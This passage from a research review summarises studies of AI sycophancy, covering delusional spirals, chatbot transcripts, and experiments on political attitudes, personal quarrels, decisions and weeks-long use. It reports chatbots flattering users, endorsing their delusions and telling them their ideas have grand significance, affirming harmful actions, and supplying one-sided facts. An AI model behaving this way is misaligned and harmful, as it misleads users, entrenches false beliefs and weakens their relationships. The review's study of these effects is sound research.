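|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule and so doesn't help distinguish them. People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot, and most of the others at least learned that their guess was doubtful.

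A fifth version was instructed to praise participants enthusiastically but given no guidance on sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. They did no worse than users of the ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples seems to have done more harm than any flattery. Since every sequence was also a genuine example of the rule, the experiment closely matches Chandra's truthful sycophant.

The difference in discovery between contradicting and confirming sequences could have been due to chance, and the difference between contradicting sequences and the ordinary chatbot was only just significant. Also, 16.1% of people who saw random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. But even if all those dropouts had failed, about a quarter of the random group would have found the rule, still several times the rate with the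 ordinary chatbot. A bigger limitation is that the puzzle took about five minutes and nobody cared much about the answer, whereas the supplement user has months of sleep and some money invested in hers.

### Two chatbots discussing a missed lunch

In Chandra's model, only the user has a belief. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Technological folie à deux* that a chatbot and its user can amplify each other's beliefs, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. They compare this to folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

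To demonstrate it, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot. The user began by saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The researchers varied the user's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation lasted 10 turns, and a third copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

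Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, after allowing for how paranoid each speaker had already been. The product of the two is about 0.17, so about 17% of a rise in the user's paranoia appears to return to the user through the chatbot's next reply. The total effect would be larger, because each speaker's paranoia also carries over from one message to the next.

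These figures describe GPT-4o-mini better than they describe people. A language model playing a paranoid character is likely to stay in character when the other side agrees, while a real person might have asked a colleague about the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking.

### Transcripts from nineteen users

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same loop in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated their transcripts, which contained 390,447 messages. Most participants came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and at least ten had mainly used GPT-4o. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

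The researchers then estimated how each delusional message changed the odds of later ones. There are four possible directions of influence, since each speaker can influence the other and also themselves. In simplified form, the equations are

log-odds that the user's next message is delusional = user's baseline + β₁ × chatbot's influence + β₂ × user's own influence

log-odds that the chatbot's next message is delusional = chatbot's baseline + β₃ × user's influence + β₄ × chatbot's own influence

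Each influence builds up with new delusional messages and fades with every turn:

influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence one turn ago + delusional messages since then)

β measures how strong an influence is and λ how fast it fades. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of turns it takes to lose half its strength. The fourth column below adds up the effect of one delusional message over all later turns, and the last is the average influence that Mehta and colleagues found across the real conversations. Both are in log-odds.

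| Direction | Strength β | Half-life in turns | Total effect of one message | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them. For a typical pair with no earlier delusional messages, a delusional message from the user raised the chance that the chatbot's next reply was delusional from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raised the chance that the user's next message was delusional from about 5% to 8%. The chatbot's influence faded more slowly, and by the third turn it was larger than the user's.

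Mehta and colleagues conclude that people trigger sharp increases in delusional talk and chatbots sustain them. This is right about timing, but a user's message has more total effect on the chatbot than a chatbot's message has on the user. The chatbots' average influence was higher largely because they produced delusional messages nearly twice as often. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier analysis of these transcripts, found that in 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

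The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's own earlier messages. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with that. This complicates the usual explanation, because an assistant could stop deferring to its user and still repeat its own past errors. The result also fits the Arizona experiment on repeated falsehoods, in which most models corrected their false answers when shown them in a new conversation.

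A rough calculation from the table suggests that the loop sustains itself only in some cases. When the influences have average strength, delusional talk eventually falls to about 6% of the user's messages and 12% of the chatbot's, even after a stretch in which every message was delusional. If the chatbot's influence on itself is one standard deviation stronger, the chatbot can keep endorsing delusions in more than 90% of its messages for as long as the conversation lasts. The equations reset all influence to zero when a new conversation starts, so they can't show what happens when an assistant remembers earlier conversations.

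It is harder to establish that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. A model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the data clearly worse, so the chatbots' messages helped predict what users wrote next. But a manic episode or a shift to a stranger topic could have affected both speakers and shown up in the chatbot's messages first. The labels may also exaggerate the link, because the language model that assigned them read the three preceding messages as context. A delusional message from the chatbot could therefore have made an ambiguous reply from the user look delusional too. And since everyone in the sample had experienced a delusional episode, the strength of the influence in each direction may be quite different for ordinary users.

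### Which assumptions produce the spiral

The high rates in Chandra's model require two assumptions. The first is that the assistant's replies depend on what the user believes, and the second is that the user gives those replies more weight than they deserve. Without the first, the assistant is just unreliable, and its honest replies eventually outweigh the others, unless it gives no honest replies. Without the second, the user is the informed user, whose risk is about 1% or less.

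Other assumptions mostly set the size of the effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and idealizes the user. The objection is fair, but the tipping point doesn't depend on the user being ideal. It would come sooner if she always stated the opinion she leaned toward instead of picking one at random. The number of users who spiral also depends on the even prior, the strength of each finding, the limit of 100 rounds and the definition of a catastrophic spiral, which includes users who reach 99% once and then recover.

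The value of π matters more, because it determines whether a false belief can sustain itself. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on SycEval. But SycEval's count included cases where a model switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Switches from right to wrong made up about 15% of its interactions, just below the 1/6 at which false beliefs become self-sustaining. Neither figure really measures π, since SycEval recorded how models responded to objections. The rate also varies between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites SpiralBench, a test with simulated users in which GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more.

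A fixed π is probably too optimistic for assistants that adapt to their users. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which sycophancy rises and falls with the user's satisfaction. In that model, spirals developed faster and sycophancy could emerge without anyone building it in. The models of a naive user, however, start where the loop between agreement and trust would end. She trusts the assistant completely from the first round and never checks anything, so these models cannot show trust growing or checking declining.

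The most pessimistic assumption is that the user has no other source of information. Suppose she also hears impartial reports from elsewhere, each as informative as one of the assistant's findings. At π = 0.2, one report for every five answers is enough to keep false beliefs from sustaining themselves. At π = 0.5, she needs two reports per answer, which is more than most people would get from friends and newspapers on a question like hers. A single trial result that is 20 times as likely if the supplement does nothing would cancel about seven agreeable answers, if she heard about it and believed it.

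Another model from the same three researchers, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti's *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), shows how much evidence it might take to reverse a belief that has already formed. It treats belief as a continuous quantity H, the log-odds of the falsehood, so 0 means undecided. In the symmetric case,

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh H − evidence

The first term is the feedback. Its gain, a, is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how much she likes being flattered. The second term is her natural tendency to return to doubt, at a rate set by r. A false belief fades by itself when a is below 2r, but when a is above 2r, even a slight leaning grows until the two terms balance.

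With r = 0.5 and no evidence, a gain of 1.5 brings a user who leans toward a falsehood to 84% confidence in it, and a gain of 2 brings her to 90%. Dislodging the second belief requires nearly three times as much sustained evidence (0.90 on the model's scale, compared with 0.33). Nobody has measured these gains in real users, so the numbers only illustrate the pattern. If the pattern holds, a survey of users' confidence would miss most of the entrenchment, and the supplement user would be much easier to persuade in her first weeks with the assistant than after a few months.

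## What one conversation does to beliefs and decisions

In models of delusional spirals, each agreeable answer pushes a user further toward what she already thinks. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring people's opinions or choices after a single conversation. In some experiments, sycophantic assistants made people's views more extreme or left them more convinced that they were in the right. In another, an ordinary assistant that was clearly sycophantic still brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

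### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reported three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to affirm one group's view of gun control and to question another's, and had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked with the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5, and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

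Talking with the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with the disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain. If people on both sides of an issue move away from the middle of the scale, the two sides grow further apart. One short conversation can therefore cause some polarization and some entrenchment.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that the chatbots without special instructions had no such effect, and that even the sycophantic and disagreeable versions shifted attitudes only some of the time. So the version that polarized people was more sycophantic than the one they would normally get, although a user can come close to it by asking for arguments on her side.

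The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of sycophancy changes minds. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. One-sided facts were the main reason participants became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. So a company that removed the validation would make its assistant less pleasant without removing much of its influence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* found something similar with its number puzzle, where the choice of examples did more harm than praise did.

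Participants also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, whereas they saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Disagreement can change more minds than agreement. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked with one of three types of chatbot before discussing an issue with another person, and the chatbot that opposed their view shifted their opinions the most. Eder and colleagues found the same in their experiment on trust. But disagreement may not work on everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political stance. Moderates seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes held to them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. That pattern comes from reading the conversations,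 so it is a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

### Quarrels and apologies

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, looked at personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general advice questions, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". A chart in the paper labels each model with its difference from the 39%, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives these differences as 38 to 55 percentage points. The models therefore endorsed about 87% of the actions, more than twice the human rate, rather than the 58% that a relative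 increase would give.

The models also endorsed 51% of actions in Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 47% of actions in a set of harmful plans, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The headline figure of 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47. It can't be a relative increase on the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of this chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared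 with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
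| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. Even these effects were large for a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the disapproving adviser apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may explain part of the difference.

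Using a neutral, machine-like tone instead of a warm one did not reduce the reply's influence on people's judgements. People who thought the reply came from an AI were influenced as much as those who thought a person had written it, even though they trusted the AI less. People who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more.

The experiments compared an approving assistant with a disapproving one and had no neutral adviser, because the researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. This makes it impossible to tell how much the sycophantic assistant raised people's conviction and how much the other one lowered it. In the experiment with real conflicts, people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 out of 7 after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. The sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference if people would have said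 4.2 before talking to anyone, and none of it if they would have said 5.2. People telling their own side of a quarrel tend to think they were mostly right, so both chatbots probably contributed. In either case, the sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to apologize than a more critical adviser would have.

### Thirty kinds of decision

Conlon and Schwardmann's study included people who used no AI. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten of thirty possible decisions. For example, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, chose how much to give a stranger, estimated a tax bill, and rated a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most of the decisions could affect their pay.

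Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk with an ordinary assistant for about three minutes, or talk with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. In all thirty tasks, the ordinary assistant also agreed with people more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticized them.

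People who leaned in opposite directions and decided alone ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The only task with a marginally significant increase was deciding how much to pay for coffee.

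One conversation shows how an agreeable assistant can moderate a choice. A participant was leaning toward keeping most of the $1,000 in savings. The assistant said this made sense, asked how a 15% fall in the stock fund would feel, and suggested keeping 80% in savings and investing the rest. The participant liked this and put $200 in the fund. A model rated the assistant 8 out of 9 for agreement, even though the assistant had introduced an option the participant hadn't mentioned.

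The 0.22 figure may be a little high because three of the tasks offered only two options, and any added randomness in people's choices on these would tend to make the groups' choices more similar. When the researchers replaced those choices with how confident people were in them, the overall reduction fell to about 0.13, which was still statistically significant.

The narrowing was partly an improvement. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. On the other tasks, it is harder to say whether the narrowing helped. Two people who feel differently about risk should invest differently, and an assistant that steers both toward a compromise could leave each with a worse choice.

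The more sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect on the gap in choices, which was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without AI. But after talking with it, people were surer that the right answer lay on the side they had been leaning toward, and the gap in certainty between the two groups grew by 0.12 standard deviations. With the ordinary assistant, this gap shrank slightly, possibly by chance. Extra sycophancy therefore seems to have made people more entrenched without changing what they chose, as with the supplement users whose estimates stayed the same while their certainty grew.

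Most experts did not expect the ordinary assistant to bring people together. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push choices apart. Only 10.0% expected choices to converge as much as they did with the ordinary assistant. The survey had just asked about sycophancy, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. But predictions differed little between senior and junior researchers, or between computer scientists and economists.

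### How typical the assistant was

These results would be less reassuring if the assistants people normally use were more sycophantic than those in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the main chat products in September 2026. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but 73.5% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the extra-sycophantic one. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

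This comparison covers only a model's first reply to a stranger. Tang and colleagues found that models often give way later in a conversation, and Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile can make them much more agreeable. An assistant that has months of history with the supplement user could be closer to the more sycophantic version than the comparison suggests.

Companies seem to have little to gain from making assistants more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance. Rathje and colleagues found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, but that is compatible with these results because their study compared them with a chatbot that challenged users.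 As in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people seem to want about as much agreement as they already get.

The researchers tested whether people turn to AI for the decisions on which it does the most harm. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather use an AI conversation on it or save the conversation for a later task. The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap about equally whether or not participants had wanted its help. Participants wanted help more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones.

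### Subtracting the slant

Why would an assistant that mostly supports people's leanings bring their choices together? Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect assistants to be sycophantic and allow for it. In their model, two users hold different views about some quantity, and the assistant has evidence of its own. It reports what the evidence suggests, shifted by some amount toward the side that the user leans to. This shift is the slant. Each user removes the slant she expects and combines what is left with her own view:

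new view = (1 − w) × old view + w × (report with expected slant removed)

The weight w is higher when the user thinks the assistant's evidence is good compared with her own. It is lower when she is unsure how large the slant is. Subtracting one user's new view from the other's gives

change in gap = w × (2 × unexpected slant − old gap)

where the unexpected slant is the actual slant minus the expected one.

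Suppose a believer thinks the supplement adds 20 minutes of sleep, a sceptic thinks it adds none, and the assistant's evidence points to 10. Both people give the assistant a weight of 0.5.

| Actual slant | Expected slant | Report to believer | Report to sceptic | Believer's new view | Sceptic's new view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
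| 6 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 | 6 | 22 | −2 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 | 0 | 22 | −2 | 21 | −1 | 22 |

A slant that both users expect has no effect, because they correct for it and reach the same estimate of 10 minutes. If the slant is 6 minutes and unexpected, their views still move closer together, but by less. Their views move apart only if the unexpected slant is more than half the original gap. In this example, the assistant would have to tell the believer that the supplement adds more than 20 minutes, which is more than she already thought.

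An assistant that only repeats each user's estimate would therefore leave the gap at 20 minutes, although naive users would still become more certain. The gap would widen only if the assistant exaggerated users' views.

The model fits the main results. The ordinary assistant resembled products that participants knew, so they could have expected its slant, while the more sycophantic one would have surprised them. But people don't always expect a slant. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased, and those in the experiments on personal conflicts often called them "objective", "fair" or "honest". Correcting for the slant also fails if an assistant always agrees, because its reports then contain no evidence.

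Conlon and Schwardmann see further support in how often people used AI outside the experiment. The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among the 481 who used it less often. The researchers suggest that infrequent users know less about sycophancy and so correct for it less.

The paper's formula suggests another explanation. If the two groups differed only in how much slant they expected, the extra sycophancy should have shifted both by the same amount. Instead, it reduced the convergence by about 0.23 standard deviations among weekly users and 0.06 among the others. Weekly users may give the assistant more weight, which would explain this difference, and they did rate its conversations as more useful. The estimates are noisy, and both explanations could be partly right. But if weight is the main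 difference, frequent users benefit more from an ordinary assistant and would also be more vulnerable if assistants became more sycophantic.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers compared. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the more sycophantic assistant pushes choices apart by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the ordinary one, but has almost no effect compared with no AI. The first comparison helps a company decide how to train its assistant, and the second helps predict what happens when people start using one. The experiments on personal conflicts compared approval with outright disapproval, which is a larger contrast than either of these, so their large effects provide little evidence about whether people would be better off without AI.

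The effect of a conversation also depends on which outcome is measured. People can become more certain without changing their choice, as they did with the more sycophantic assistant. They can change their feelings about political opponents without changing their views on policy. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) studied these feelings by giving chatbots a political side. Short conversations in which the chatbot did something unexpected for its side reduced affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own party and the other one. They also reduced perceived issue polarization, which is how much closer people think their own positions are to their party's than to the other party's.

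Polarization fell both when a chatbot from the participant's own side disagreed with them and when one from the other side agreed. Agreement from an opponent made people warmer toward the other party and made its members' positions seem closer to their own. Disagreement from an ally mainly made people cooler toward their own party and made its members' positions seem further from theirs. That lowers measured polarization too, but it is less clearly an improvement. Agreement can therefore reduce polarization when it comes from an unexpected source. An assistant with no apparent politics can't surprise people this way, so the result probably has little bearing on ordinary chatbots.

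*DeliberationBench*, from March 2026, compared the influence of AI conversations with that of deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth before giving their opinions again. Views shifted in much the same way in both, but partisan polarization did not fall. For example, if an assistant moves both Democrats and Republicans five points toward supporting a policy, the gap between them stays the same.

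The effect of the topic is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with and without a correct answer. However, the estimated effect for moral decisions was about half as large as for the others, and the true effect could be zero. Most of those decisions involved small sums and strangers, so the results may not apply to a quarrel with a sister or to political identity. The researchers say sycophancy could do more harm in such cases. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice, so conversations about relationships are common.

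The most important feature of a topic may be how much the assistant can add to what the user already knows. Participants in the thirty tasks had read about each decision only minutes earlier, so even a slanted assistant could mention something they had overlooked. Their choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. Longer conversations did not increase convergence, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain it. Flattery predicted the results less well than any other part of sycophancy. These are correlations within the experiment, but they agree with Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts change attitudes more than validation does.

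Most people have already heard the main arguments about gun control, which could explain why ordinary chatbots had no effect on their attitudes. In a personal quarrel, the assistant has only the user's account. It can ask about the other person's side or suggest how that person might feel, but the sycophantic replies did this less often.

By this reasoning, the supplement user would probably gain most from her first conversation, when the assistant might mention a trial she hadn't read or a cause of bad sleep she hadn't considered. By the twentieth, the assistant may have little new to tell her, though it can still agree with her.

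## What repeated use does over days and weeks

By her twentieth conversation about the supplement, the user has a habit of asking the assistant, and the assistant may have a record of her. Experiments with a single conversation can't show what difference this makes. A full test of the loop needs four things:

1. The same people from start to finish, because in a loop the effect comes back to the person who started it.
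2. Several rounds, so that the effect has time to act on its own cause.
3. At least two measurements of reliance, to show whether people act on the answers more as time passes.
4. An assistant that adapts to its user. People can come to rely more on an assistant that never changes, but their reliance can't make it more agreeable.

It also needs a comparison group whose assistant does not adapt, since people may rely more on any assistant once they are used to it.

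### A bias that grew inside a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people to an AI and on to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but participants called 53% of all the sets sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad.

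Another 50 people did the task with the network. They started with no overall bias, calling 49.9% of sets sad. On each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. In their first answers, they called 56.3% of sets sad over the whole session and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

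The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose 53% of the training answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones. A network that labels pictures "sad" 53% of the time will match about half of the answers, but one that always labels them "sad" will match 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with this slight bias, it classified every set of pictures as sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

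People did not amplify the bias as the network had. When participants who had studied the first group's answers took the network's place, they called 54.8% of sets sad, not detectably more than the first group, and the people who worked with them did not become biased. People also changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. Much of this difference came from the label. People changed their answers 32% of the time when human answers were labeled as an AI's, and 17% of the time when the network's answers were labeled as a person's.

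Repeated influence can also improve people's judgment. In another experiment, people estimated the percentage of moving dots that were heading right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and in a longer version the improvement grew from block to block. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high gradually pulled people's estimates up. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

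The faces experiment gives a rough figure for how much a bias grew as it passed from people to a network and on to other people. A bias of 3.1 points in the first group became 15.3 points in the network and 6.4 points in the people who used it, so it about doubled. By the last block it had nearly quadrupled. In a loop, a bias amplified that much on each pass would grow until something limited it. But the experiment wasn't a loop, because the two groups were different people and nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers. People who did the task alone also lost most of their bias within a few blocks. The network also pushed everyone in the same direction, which would lead them to share an error, whereas a sycophantic assistant pushes each user toward her own view.

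### Whether reliance grows

Reliance may start so high that it has little room to grow. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions about science, logic or probability, one after another, with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and an accurate one was no more persuasive.

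Reliance was high in the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A good record did not raise it much. The supplement user rarely gets such evidence, so she may rely on the assistant heavily from the start and continue to do so. Further agreement would then add little to her reliance, which lowers the gain of the loop, but she would still be relying on the assistant too much.

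The result was different for advice about relationships. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people discussed their relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant received summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them. In all three groups, people became more willing to follow the assistant's advice, by about 0.08 points per session. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it.

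This trial comes close to meeting all four requirements. If adaptation strengthened reliance, willingness to follow advice should have grown faster in the group whose assistant had a memory. It grew an estimated 0.02 points per session faster, with a margin of error of about 0.05, so the effect of memory might have been anything from cutting the growth by a third to nearly doubling it. After the last session, people with personalized assistants were no more likely than the others to accept impossible suggestions for using a household object. However, an assistant can remember personal details without agreeing more, so the trial tested memory more than sycophancy. Every group also used an AI, so part of the growth may have come from getting used to the study.

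In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked with an assistant every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it either encourage or avoid a friendly relationship with the user. Users of the friendlier versions scored 2.7 points higher out of 100 on a measure of reliance that included acting on the assistant's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it.

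The topic had a larger effect. In the first week, people assigned to discuss personal matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those assigned to discuss politics, and by the fourth week the gap had grown to 10.1 points. Letting the assistant remember earlier chats mostly made no difference.

About 23% of participants grew more attached to the assistant while liking it less. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Over the same period, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions. A company that trains on ratings from early conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly assistant later, and would miss their growing attachment.

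### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

The longest direct test of sycophancy is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. The researchers compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, whose replies they ran through the model a second time to remove validating language. The earlier experiments on personal conflicts had no such neutral version.

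The first three studies looked at what people want from an assistant and what a single conversation gives them:

- In the first, 228 people said they wanted care and recognition more from people close to them than from an AI, but wanted information about equally from both.
- In the second, 391 people discussed a real situation with an assistant. They rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for care (by 0.54 standard deviations), recognition (0.73) and certainty (0.39), but not for information.
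- In the third, 592 people thought about raising the same situation with someone they trusted. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26).

The third result matters for verification because a user who feels she has already discussed the supplement enough will hear less from a friend who calls it a placebo, and that friend is one of her few outside checks.

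In the fourth study, a three-week trial, researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, often involving something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic assistant than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. They reported stronger intentions to act on the assistant's advice.

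The sycophantic group was no more certain of its views than the neutral group, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The groups also did not differ in intellectual humility, in how well people felt others understood them, or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. People can therefore come to rely more on an agreeable assistant without becoming more entrenched in their views. Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots did make people more certain about politics, but mainly by giving one-sided facts, and an assistant has few facts to offer about a user's own friendships.

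The difference in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then persisted. A strong feedback loop would be expected to widen the difference from week to week, but the assistant kept no memory between conversations, so it could not become more agreeable as people relied on it more. The trial therefore measures only how strongly agreement affects reliance. People did increasingly feel that the assistant understood them as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version.

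In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant did. Some of the large effects in the earlier conflict experiments may therefore have come from the disapproving assistant.

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three styles in short, unlabelled conversations and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective.

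If companies let users choose an assistant's style, many may choose the agreement that developers have trained out. But the result doesn't show that people want more agreement than they already get, because nobody could choose an ordinary assistant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants slightly preferred an ordinary assistant to an extra-sycophantic one.

### Eight weeks of hidden counter-argument

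*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an assistant could slowly change people's opinions during ordinary use. In the study, 3,160 registered voters in three US states used a purpose-built chatbot with the usual commercial features. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the normal chatbot for eight more weeks, and some then had one openly persuasive conversation.

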